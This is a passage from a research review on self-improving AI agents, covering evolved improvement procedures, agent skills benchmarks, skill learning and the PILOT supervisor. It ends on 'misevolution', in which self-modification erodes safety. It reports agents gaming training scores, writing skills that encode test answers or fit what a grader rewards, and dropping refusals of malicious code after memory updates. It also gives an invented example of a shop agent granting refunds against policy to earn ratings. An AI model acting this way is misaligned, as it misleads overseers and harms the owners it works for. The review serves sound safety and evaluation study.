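Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. They took programs that had evolved on paper review and robotics and applied them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. With the improvement procedure frozen, 50 iterations raised the score from 0% to 63.0%. The starting agent's procedure reached a median of 0% in the same number of iterations. Transferring only the evolved procedure gave 62.0%, and transferring only the evolved task-solver gave 10.0%, so nearly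 all of the benefit came from the procedure.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a system can learn to improve agents and use that ability elsewhere. But the advantage seems to be mostly speed. When the researchers let the procedure keep changing and ran the search for 200 iterations, the evolved programs reached 64.0% and the plain starting agent reached 61.0%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, which agrees with Wen's survey.

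The evolved procedures had added a log of every version's scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done, both of which a careful developer might also add. One stored note describes an edit that went wrong. Version 64 judged 61% of papers correctly and accepted 53% of them. After a change in the next version, version 66 judged 52% correctly and accepted 94%. The agent noted that it had overcorrected and planned stricter rules for rejection. With only about 100 papers, chance could explain part of the fall in accuracy, but not the jump in acceptances. An agent that reads its own scores can easily respond to noise, but here the acceptance rates in the log helped it see a real fault.

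Even here, the agents could not change how the system scored them or chose parents in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say these limits make the experiments safer and more stable, although they have let agents edit the rule for choosing parents in preliminary tests. They also hid the test tasks from the agents, but point out that an agent could still game the training score. More broadly, they worry that such systems could come to change themselves faster than people can audit the changes.

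## Skills written by people and skills written by the model

Adding a skill changes much less of an agent than rewriting its code does. Skills written by people raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points on SkillsBench, the main benchmark for skills, but skills that a model wrote for itself before starting a task did not help. Both results apply more narrowly than this summary suggests.

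### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing at least a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that lets Claude edit PDF files, for instance to fill in a form. Claude could already understand PDFs but had trouble changing them.

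The harness doesn't show the model everything at once. A skill for the invoice bug might have these parts:

| Part | When it reaches the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | At startup, for every installed skill | "date-bugs: use when an invoice or report shows the wrong date" |
| Instructions | When the agent activates the skill | Check the time-zone conversion first, then run the tests under Tokyo time |
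| Scripts | The agent can run them without reading them | A program that runs the tests in several time zones |
| Reference documents | When the agent needs them | A list of the shop's servers and their clocks |

O'Reilly, the technology publisher, estimates that each skill uses about 100 tokens at startup, so a library of 50 would use about 5,000. The drawback is that the agent has to choose a skill by its description. Claude Code and Codex have the model judge relevance from the name and description, while Gemini CLI gives it a separate tool for activating a skill. If the description doesn't match the bug report, the agent may never read the instructions, however good they are.

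### How much curated skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 tasks, such as filling in a court form or scheduling machines in a factory, from 11 domains. A fixed test program decided whether each run passed. The agents worked with no skills, with curated skills (written and reviewed by people), or with skills the agents had generated themselves. The task instructions never specified which skill to use. The table covers 7,308 runs with seven pairings of model and harness.

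| Model and harness | No skills | Curated skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini CLI | 31.3% | 48.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 22.0% | 45.3% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30.6% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 30.6% | 44.5% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 27.6% | 41.2% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 17.3% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
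| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 11.0% | 27.7% | 11.0% |

Curated skills raised every model's score, by 13.6 to 23.3 points and 16.2 on average. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, scored higher with skills than Opus 4.5 did without them.

The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. In a task outside both domains, agents had to identify flood-risk stations from measurements of river flow. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and passed 2.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 80% with a curated skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequency and explained how to fit it.

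Without skills, the agents did about equally well in software engineering (34.4%) and healthcare (34.2%). The gain from a skill therefore depended on whether it supplied something the agents lacked, rather than on how often they failed. Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold for adding agents would not have predicted the difference in gains between the two fields.

A later version of the paper, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), covers 87 tasks and 18 pairings of model and harness. The average gain is almost the same, at 16.6 points, but it varies more between models. GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 4.1. The gain in software engineering was 11.6 points. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

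The harness also mattered more once skills were available. Without skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.0% in Gemini CLI and 33.8% in another harness, OpenHands. With skills, it scored 60.8% and 52.8%. The agent used a relevant skill in 90% of runs in Gemini CLI, compared with 54% in OpenHands. The published counts imply that when the agent ignored the skills in OpenHands, it succeeded about 34% of the time, the same as without skills. Those runs may have involved different tasks, but finding the skill seems to have been a problem for Gemini in OpenHands. This doesn't explain every gap between harnesses, because Claude Opus 4.7 also gained less in OpenHands than in Claude Code, although it used the skills slightly more often in OpenHands.

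None of this shows that skills make an agent more consistent. The February paper suggests that they add variance, because its confidence intervals are slightly wider with skills. But the higher success rate with skills is enough to explain the wider intervals, since a rate of 41% varies more by chance than one of 24%.

### Whether the gain would carry over to ordinary use

The average comes from tasks that the benchmark's maintainers chose partly because skills helped with them. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers checked this by running agents with and without them. According to the later paper, reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference. This selection makes sense for a benchmark that compares skills, but it makes 16 points a poor estimate of what a skill would add to an arbitrary task.

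*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, gives other reasons to expect smaller gains in practice. Contributors wrote the skills for their own tasks. One skill for analysing hedge-fund filings has a script that compares the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as the task. The skill fits the task far better than one from a public library would, though it doesn't contain the answer. With it, the score on this task rose from 0% to 75%, one of the largest gains in the study. According to the review, the healthcare figure also rests on only two tasks, and every task came with a suitable skill, so the agents never had to find one in a large library.

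The critique's last objection is that the fixed test programs leave out work that requires judgement, such as assessing whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. Skills might help more with such work than with calculations, so the omission could bias the result in either direction.

Li and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem by reporting that the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a quality scale of 0 to 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills. In the later version, they also move the two healthcare tasks into a natural-science group of 14, which gained 28.8 points. They describe the skills as independent of the tasks, drawn from public repositories or the contributors' earlier experience, and say that automatic checks reject skills containing task-specific details. But the February version already had a similar rule, and the hedge-fund skill was included anyway.

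Skills from public libraries can also be unsafe. O'Reilly cites a study of 31,132 community skills in which 26.1% had at least one exploitable vulnerability, such as hidden instructions or a script that could leak data. Anyone installing a skill should read it first, including its scripts.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which agents choose from an installed library and may carry memories from earlier work. It describes the design but has no results yet.

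### Are shorter skills better?

In the February results, tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points, while tasks with four or more gained 5.9. Li and colleagues also compared skills by how extensive their documentation was, and found that compact skills raised the pass rate by 17.1 points while the most comprehensive ones lowered it by 2.9. They conclude that two or three focused modules work better than exhaustive documentation.

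This advice is plausible, but the experiment compared different tasks rather than long and short skills for the same task. A task that needs four skills may be harder to help with. The comprehensive group also has only 140 runs, or about four tasks. In the later version, it has five tasks and a gain of 0.7 points. Tasks with four or more skills again gained less than the rest, at 10.1 points compared with 18 to 19.

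The paper's setup may have put long documents at an unusual disadvantage. According to its appendix, the agents' context held 8,000 tokens, with the oldest turns dropped first, whereas Anthropic's research agents had 200,000. If that limit applied in all three harnesses, a long skill could have pushed out much of the agent's recent work.

### How a correct skill can do harm

Agents did worse with curated skills on 16 of the 84 tasks in the February version, even though reviewers had checked the skills for errors. With the invoice bug, this could happen even if the skill for date bugs were accurate and had worked several times.

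- **It doesn't fit the task.** A customer reports that the day and month are swapped. The description mentions wrong dates, so the agent opens the skill and begins with the time-zone conversion, which was working. It wastes several steps and may break the conversion.
- **It conflicts with another instruction.** The skill tells the agent to add a test for every time zone, but the shop's owner has asked for the smallest possible change. The agent has to decide which instruction to follow.
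- **It crowds the context.** Over time the skill has grown to cover leap years, daylight saving and the Japanese calendar. The agent loads all of it for a one-line fix, and the customer's actual complaint becomes a small part of what the model reads.

Agents become more likely to choose the wrong skill as a library grows. O'Reilly describes research on collections of 200 to 200,000 skills in which agents confused skills with similar descriptions. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy worked better than a flat list, and the advantage grew with the library.

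Li and colleagues compared runs with and without skills on some of the tasks where results got worse in the later version. On a cruise-control task, the skill led agents to use a sophisticated optimization method instead of a simpler solution. When translating a program from Python to Scala, agents followed the skill's general recipe instead of the direct approach they would otherwise have taken. When detecting stolen data in network traffic, they followed the skill to a tool they couldn't debug. The researchers suggest that every skill should state when it does not apply and offer a simpler fallback.

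These explanations are reasonable, but the measured harm is small. In the later version, 13 of 87 tasks got worse, and the largest drop was 7.4 points. With 54 runs per task in each condition, that drop is four fewer successes. It could easily be chance, since even a skill that made no difference would lower the score on some tasks.

The February version reports a much larger drop of 39.3 points on a task that merges product categories from Amazon, Facebook and Google. Agents with the skill ran out of time on every attempt, which would fit a method too heavy for the task. But the same paper lists this task among those that no agent solved under any condition, which contradicts the reported drop. The later version doesn't include the task. So SkillsBench gives believable examples of correct skills doing harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

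### Skills the model writes before it starts

For the self-generated condition in February, Li and colleagues added a prompt to each task telling the agent to work out what knowledge it needed, write one to five reusable skill documents, and then solve the task with them. They ran this on the four Claude models and GPT-5.2. On average, the five models scored 1.3 points lower than they did without skills. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.2, which lost 5.6 points. The Claude models' changes ranged from −2.1 to +1.4, all within the margin of error, and averaged about −0.3.

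Some of the documents were too vague to help. For example, they advised using a common data-processing library without saying how. In manufacturing and finance, the models often failed to notice that they needed specialist knowledge. A model that writes from general knowledge can organise what it knows but can't add facts it lacks. Writing the documents also takes time that the agent could have spent on the task.

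Li and colleagues conclude that models "cannot reliably author the procedural knowledge they benefit from consuming". That is too broad, because SkillsBench did not test skills distilled from an agent's own attempts and the feedback on them. The agent wrote its instructions before it had attempted the task. O'Reilly relays a similar criticism from an engineer on HackerNoon, who compares this condition to asking a model to think harder before it starts. The engineer reports much better results with skills built from real debugging sessions, though O'Reilly gives no figures.

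The later version gives the model a better chance to write a good skill. One agent inspects the task's files and writes the skill with the help of Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills, but it has instructions not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempts the task with that skill. The results were worse than in February:

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
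|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned its self-written skill. They had picked runs with extreme results, so the proportion may not be typical, but if many other agents also ignored their skills, bad advice in those skills can't explain most of the 11-point losses. Missing runs, which count as failures, explain at most about one point of the loss for GPT-5.5 and three for Gemini. The cause of the rest is unclear.

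In Claude Code, the writing agent and the solving agent worked in the same sandbox within one run, and writing the skill could use up the run. On one task, the writing agent had produced a correct 3D file in a temporary folder, but the run ended before the solving agent delivered anything.

Some self-written skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. For a task about the mass of a 3D-printed part, the model wrote that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. The solving agents ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill had warned against this assumption. However, the example is not clear-cut, because the maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.

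The clearest success for a self-written skill is misleading. On a task about fixing a web page whose layout kept shifting, Claude passed with its own skill and failed with the curated one. But Claude had written its skill after inspecting the page, and had included the names of the faulty components and the identifiers that the test would check, so the skill contained the answers for that particular page. A developer has to try a self-written skill on a different task of the same kind to find out whether it is useful.

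## Skills learned from the agent's own runs

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before attempting the task. An agent that writes a skill afterwards can draw on what it tried and what resulted. Writing skills afterwards sometimes helps a great deal, but the gains differ widely between models, and a plain record of earlier attempts can help as much as a library of skills.

### The learning cycle

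An agent that learns from its own runs repeats six steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

| Step | With the invoice bug | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The agent fixes the date on the invoices | It succeeds by luck or by a shortcut, such as skipping a slow test |
| Feedback | The tests pass | No test checks the date the customer sees, so a failed fix counts as a success |
| Extraction | The agent writes "check the time-zone conversion first" | It records a detail of this one case, or credits a step that made no difference |
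| Storage | The harness adds the skill to the library | The skill duplicates or contradicts an older one |
| Retrieval | Another date bug arrives and the harness loads the skill | The harness loads the wrong skill or misses the right one |
| Revision | The skill fails on a leap-year bug, so the agent adds a rule | The new rule breaks cases that the old version handled |

Unlike an ordinary failure, which affects one task, a bad skill can affect every later task where the harness loads it. The skill also looks trustworthy because it came from a run that passed.

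Researchers test such learning by rerunning the task the agent learned from, giving it a new task, or letting it keep learning over a long series of tasks. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, distinguishes between these designs and warns against treating every gain from stored text as proof that a skill transfers.

### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, described an early agent of this kind, which learned to play Minecraft by writing programs and keeping those that worked. It repeats this loop:

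1. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's inventory, surroundings and past results.
2. The harness retrieves the five most relevant stored programs, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can build on them.
3. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages, along with messages from the game such as how many iron ingots are missing.
4. Another GPT-4 instance reads the state of the game, judges whether the program worked and suggests a correction if it didn't. After four failed rounds, the agent gets a different task.
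5. If the program worked, the harness stores it with a description for later searches.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. Its progress levelled off in the later stages without its skill library, and it found 73% fewer items without the GPT-4 judge.

The researchers then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 and needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds. The library made the agent faster, but the test was too easy to show whether the library also made the agent more reliable.

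Minecraft suits this method because the game gives exact feedback. A program meant to craft an axe either leaves an axe in the inventory or doesn't, and a failed attempt does little harm. The recipes are also the same in every world, so a working program stays useful. However, the GPT-4 judge, not the game, decided whether a task had succeeded, and it sometimes made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider. That kind of mistake only keeps a good skill out of the library. Accepting a failed attempt is more dangerous because it adds a bad skill. This is more likely in ordinary software work, where passing tests are often weaker evidence of success than an item in an inventory.

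### A skill library compared with a plain record

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning on less tidy work. It used five series of 100 tasks, in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, each arranged roughly from easy to hard so that earlier tasks would give practice in skills needed later. After each task, the agent saw its score and feedback and could write or revise skills. The baseline was the same agent with its memory and skills erased before every task.

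Learning raised the score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. The average gain was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16% of the baseline score. But the learning agent kept both its skills and a record of earlier tasks with their feedback, so Guan and colleagues also tested a version that kept the record but could not write skills. They did this with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three fields, and averaged the scores over tasks where every version gave a valid answer:

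| What the agent kept from earlier tasks | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| A record of the tasks and feedback | 0.585 |
| The record and a skill library | 0.582 |

On average, then, adding the skill library to the record did not improve results, though it did seem to help with some kinds of task. On questions with one exact answer, the version with skills scored higher in five of six comparisons and tied in the other. The version without skills did better on open-ended questions in five of six. Fixed procedures may help an agent produce an exact answer but make it less flexible when a question has many good answers.

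A skill library may also become more useful once the full record no longer fits into the context. In healthcare, Opus 4.7 scored 0.658 with the full record, 0.631 with skills added, and 0.574 when it retrieved only pieces of the record. This result covers one model in one field, but it suggests that skills can summarize experience better than excerpts do.

Some of the overall gain probably came from learning what the grader rewarded. In one skill, Opus instructed later agents to write the answer file first because some turns were cut short, and to cover several aspects of a question because a language model might grade the answer. This advice is sensible for the benchmark but would not help a doctor or a lawyer.

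Guan and colleagues report no repeated runs and did not retest the agents on earlier tasks. Their results therefore don't show whether the gains last, or whether a skill revised on task 80 still works on task 10.

### Trying the same task again

Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClawBench*, used an easier test of learning. An agent attempted a task, received its grade and a summary of the run, and wrote skills. A fresh agent then repeated the same task with those skills. The researchers also tried skills written before the first attempt, as in SkillsBench. They ran 101 tasks once per condition with five models in two harnesses. These are the results in one of them, nanobot:

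| Model | No skills | Skills written beforehand | Skills written after a first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.7% | 87.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.5% | 59.9% | 54.3% |

The changes other than DeepSeek's are small, and with one run per task, any of them could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also had little room to improve. But Qwen, which had failed much of the task the first time, did slightly worse when it repeated the task after learning from it.

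DeepSeek's collapse seems more likely to come from a technical failure in the longer procedure than from harmful self-written skills. In three of the four collapses across both harnesses, the agent had written no skills, so bad advice can't explain those near-zero scores. Peng and colleagues attribute most of the losses in their study to skills that were poor or didn't fit, but that explanation can't apply to these three cases.

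The results from the other harness, OpenClaw, are even less informative. All five models scored between 18% and 20% there without skills, including GPT-5.4, which scored 96% in nanobot. Such similar scores from different models suggest that something in the setup prevented most tasks from working.

A small control experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake other effects for learning. On four tasks, skills written beforehand raised the score by 4 points, while an empty skill raised it by 20. The content of an empty skill can't explain that gain. But the repeat run also has a different prompt and a fresh context, and chance alone can change an average over four tasks a lot.

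Learning skills can also cost more than it saves. On 12 tasks that Peng and colleagues ran with GPT-5.4 mini in OpenClaw, creating skills slightly lowered the score and raised the cost from $1.26 to between $3.75 and $4.13. Runs that used the finished skills were no cheaper than direct runs, so reusing the skills would never recover the expense.

### Do stronger models learn better skills?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, tested whether skills carry over to similar tasks. They made 20 families of eight or nine tasks that share a workflow but differ in subject. The agent starts each family without skills and updates its library after every task, using its own record and feedback on what was missing or wrong. The table shows five of the 11 models:

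| Model | Success without learning | Success with learning | Tasks that used a stored skill | Skills written per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | 46% | 1.05 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | 33% | 2.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 53% | 2.55 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 44.6% | 12% | 5.45 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | 85% | 1.10 |

Six of the 11 models improved, one stayed the same and four got worse, for an average gain of about 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger models combine their experience into one stable procedure, while weaker ones collect fragments. Opus 4.6 and Qwen-Coder-Next fit this description. GPT-5.3-Codex is an exception, since it also kept about one skill per family and used it on most tasks but lost six points. If that skill contained a mistake, it would have affected most tasks in the family.

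The same model had the largest average gain in ContinualSkillBench, where it kept a record of earlier tasks as well as a skill library. In SkillFlow, it had only the library. The record accounted for most of the gain in the ContinualSkillBench fields where Guan and colleagues tested it separately. It may therefore explain the different results, but the two benchmarks also used different tasks.

Library size was also a poor guide to success in ContinualSkillBench. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less often, and an automatic grader rated them lower. GPT-4o still improved slightly more than Opus 4.7, which performed best of the three models without learning.

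*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that every learning method it tested beat having no skills, but none was best across all tasks and models. Stronger models didn't consistently write better skills.

There is better evidence that moderately able models benefit most from a library. In *SEAR* (2026), models write programs to control robots and carry skills over to later tasks. The largest gains went to models that succeeded 30% to 80% of the time. Kimi-K3, for example, rose from 30.1% to 51.9% on one benchmark, above GPT-5.6 Sol's score with or without a library. Very weak models may not be able to follow a skill, and very strong ones may not need it. Across 1,510 pairs of model and task, the library added 8 to 10 points compared with a repeat run without one. This result is more convincing than most because the comparison excludes the benefit of simply trying again.

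### What happens as the library grows

None of these benchmarks tests a single library used for many kinds of work over a long time. SkillFlow, for instance, empties the library after each task family. Other studies suggest several ways a growing library can stop helping.

As the number of skills grows, the agent may no longer find the right one. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes a controlled test in which the agent chose the right skill 96% to 98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. A wrong choice can make the agent more likely to fail at its task. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), one robot system succeeded 93% of the time when it retrieved relevant skills and examples, but 66% when the harness filled the prompt with random ones.

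Repeated revision can also make a good skill worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) traces an agent's changes to a rule for reading numbers from documents. One case led the agent to keep units such as "mg" in its answers, another led it to drop units already stated in the question, and a third changed the rule again for currencies. Each edit was reasonable for its case, but the agent had no record of why the earlier version existed. Other skills accumulated details that mattered only once, or lost useful content when the agent overwrote them. In a robot project described in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, one skill for interpreting what the robot sees grew to 3,056 lines with 33 thresholds.

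A skill can become harmful without changing. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that reuse a procedure after the environment or the goal has changed, because the library doesn't retest old skills. A skill may also become harmful because the model has improved. *SkillForge* (2026) trains a model alongside its library and finds that once-useful skills can start to interfere, most often because they are too rigid. It therefore retires skills according to how well the agent performs when using them.

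*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tries simpler maintenance rules. The system deletes a skill after five rounds without use, merges a new skill with an existing one if their texts are similar enough, and turns especially useful skills into standing instructions. Deleting unused skills keeps the library small, but it could remove a skill that the agent needs only once a year, such as closing the company's accounts.

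Testing every edit seems to be a better safeguard. In *GRASP* (2026), the harness tests each proposed edit on examples the agent previously failed and others it previously passed. Two methods that updated their memory without this check fell below the no-skills baseline as text accumulated. The checked skills carried over between two medical benchmarks that used the same tool-call format, but lowered the score on a third, where the old format produced invalid calls.

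### PILOT, a supervisor that also writes skills

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PILOT in the Loop*, combine an orchestrator with automatic skill formation. A supervisor agent gives the task to one or more workers, each with its own context, and stays in contact while they work. The harness allows five kinds of communication:

- **Notification:** a worker reports progress or a risk and continues.
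- **Question:** a worker stops until the supervisor answers.
- **Result:** the harness delivers the worker's finished result.
- **Steer:** the supervisor sends guidance, which the worker reads at its next turn.
- **Abort:** the supervisor stops a worker whose run is no longer useful.

The supervisor reads parts of a worker's record only when it needs to diagnose a problem, so most of the worker's output stays out of the supervisor's context. Unlike the lead agent in Anthropic's research system, the supervisor can correct a worker while it is running.

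In one task, a worker had to write a program that would beat five others in a simulated battle for computer memory. It spent over 20 minutes adjusting its own designs against test opponents and kept getting draws. The supervisor told it to find a published program and test it against the actual five opponents. An adapted version of that program met every target.

When the supervisor sees something worth keeping, it writes a skill or a note in long-term memory, without changing the model's weights. Every worker it starts afterwards loads the new version, even within the same task.

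Xiao and colleagues first tested PILOT without anything learned from earlier tasks. The supervisor and workers ran on the same model, either GLM-5.1 or Kimi-K2.6. PILOT extends Pi, a single-agent harness, so Pi is the most informative comparison. The scores are averages of two runs.

| Benchmark and model | PILOT | Pi | Best other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
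| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi-K2.6 | 71.3% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi-K2.6 | 73.7% | 75.9% | 74.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.1 | 54.7% | 51.8% | 53.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Kimi-K2.6 | 65.1% | 59.1% | 56.6% |

PILOT came first in five of the six. In the other, it is ranked second in the paper's text but tied for third by the paper's scores. The advertised lead of up to 9.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is over Terminus-2, the harness with the lowest average. PILOT's average lead over Pi is 5.3 points, or about five of the 89 tasks.

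This is evidence against the claim that an orchestrator always makes an agent less successful. It also conflicts with Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold, since Pi already solved about two thirds of the Terminal-Bench tasks. PILOT's supervisor can leave the whole task to one worker and correct it along the way, which avoids much of the harm of dividing sequential work.

But a higher average doesn't show that PILOT is more reliable, because the paper doesn't report how often PILOT solved the same task in both runs. All the results also come from the team that built PILOT. The paper doesn't compare how many tokens PILOT and Pi used in these tests, so extra computation could explain part of PILOT's lead.

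### Which part of PILOT helps?

The paper has no ablation that removes steering, the separate contexts or the skills one at a time. The best available evidence is the researchers' own reading of the successful Terminal-Bench runs. They counted a run as helped by steering only if the supervisor identified a concrete problem and the worker succeeded by following the correction.

By this standard, steering helped in three of the 128 successful runs with GLM-5.1 (2.3%) and in 10.6% of those with Kimi-K2.6. It helped most on hard tasks and never on easy ones. Without those three GLM-5.1 runs, PILOT's score would fall by less than two points, but it leads Pi by more than six, so most of the lead must come from something else, such as separate contexts, additional workers, extra computation or chance.

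With Kimi, the runs helped by steering account for about 7.6 points, more than the whole lead of 4.4. Some of those runs might have succeeded without it. The supervisor may also have spoiled runs that were going well, as Vasudev and colleagues' critic often did, but the researchers examined only successes. Measuring the net effect of steering would require running the same system with steering and abort switched off.

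### Practising the same 89 tasks

To test learning, Xiao and colleagues repeated the Terminal-Bench tasks over 20 rounds of self-improvement. Agents wrote skills during each run without seeing the official result. After each round, the harness kept only the updates from runs that had passed the benchmark's tests.

| | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 66.3% | 68.5% |
| Best score in any round | 80.9% | 80.9% |
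| Gain | 14.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Skills, start → end | 62 → 83 | 50 → 81 |
| Output tokens per task, early → late rounds | 28,500 → 16,300 (−42.9%) | 41,900 → 22,100 (−47.4%) |

The agents were later tested on the same 89 tasks they had learned from. They were instructed to write one skill per task, name it after the task, and record the exact tools and commands that had worked. By the end, the library had almost one skill for every task. An agent could therefore look up how an earlier agent had solved the same task, which would also explain much of the fall in output tokens.

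This is still useful for a company that repeats the same jobs every week. The results don't show that PILOT gets better at new tasks, although the paper describes them as reuse on later, related tasks. The company would also need tests as good as the benchmark's to decide which skills to keep. A fairer evaluation would let the agents learn from half of the tasks and measure them on the other half.

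The gains may also be smaller than they look. Each is the difference between a starting score and the best of many later scores, so luck can only increase it. PILOT's starting scores were also lower than its scores in the tests without learning, and measured from those, the gains would be 9.0 and 9.6 points. The paper's breakdown by difficulty lists 16 and 20 additional solved tasks, but the headline gains correspond to only 13 and 11. If the breakdown counts newly solved tasks without subtracting those PILOT no longer solved, learning also made PILOT fail some tasks it had solved before.

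Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result, however. Pi and OpenCode started with the same skill library and instructions, but with GLM-5.1 their best scores were only 2.3 and 7.9 points above their starting scores. The supervisor may therefore have made learning more effective, perhaps because it could see a worker's mistakes without having made them.

Xiao and colleagues report no safety tests. Passing a benchmark shows that a procedure reached the required result, but it may have skipped a permission check. Later workers would still load it as a proven skill.

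## Safety losses after self-modification, and how developers check changes

An agent that modifies itself can complete more tasks but become less safe, for example by refusing fewer harmful requests or giving away its owner's money. Testing only task success would miss this. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for self-modification that leads to unintended harm. Developers who deploy such agents check changes in different ways, and even a strict check needs far more test runs than most developers describe.

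### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in its harness). Where possible, they ran the same safety test before and after each change, and then tried a simple fix.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses | Higher | 59.5% | 62.75% |
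| Memory, from the agent's own runs | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, written by the researchers | Acts against the user's or owner's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Handles a later task unsafely | – | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Tools from the internet | Refuses a tool with hidden malicious code | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

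To test changes to a model's weights, the researchers used models that set themselves coding tasks and trained on them. Every model became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps, and another round of safety training recovered only about three points.

In the first memory experiment, a coding agent with fixed weights worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies, which the harness then added to the agent's context. With these notes, the agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code, and the share of these requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Extra text might weaken refusals whatever it contains, so a useful control would add equally long notes on an unrelated subject. The fix was an instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules.

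In the second memory experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. After one history, in which a medical agent had learned to reassure people, the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Seven leading models never chose such shortcuts without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the 71.8% figure measures how easily a bad record can mislead a model, but not how often agents collect such records on their own.

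In the tool test, each agent handled an ordinary task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the tool it made. It then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. On average across eight models, 65.5% of cases were unsafe, and the worst model reached 76%. In about half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool was secure but the agent used it without the necessary checks. A security scan of new tools would miss those cases. The rates have no matching figure for agents that write a new tool each time, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from reuse.

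The workflow experiment let a program search for the sequence of steps that scored best on HumanEval. The winning workflow generated three answers and had the model combine them. When the request was for malicious code, this seemingly harmless last step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. A developer who added the same step by hand would presumably have had the same problem. The problem arose because the search measured only coding success, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiments.

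### How an agent learns to give refunds

Suppose the web shop from the invoice example lets an agent answer complaints, and customers rate each conversation from one to five stars. A man demands a refund for headphones he has used for a year. The shop's policy rules this out, but the agent refunds him anyway, and he gives five stars. The harness stores the conversation as a success.

A week later, a woman asks how to reset the same headphones. The harness retrieves the five-star conversation because it also concerned headphones. The agent offers her a refund she hadn't asked for, and she gives five stars too. The next search returns two refunds with five-star ratings. Nobody has attacked the agent, and its ratings are rising, so the loss appears only in the shop's accounts.

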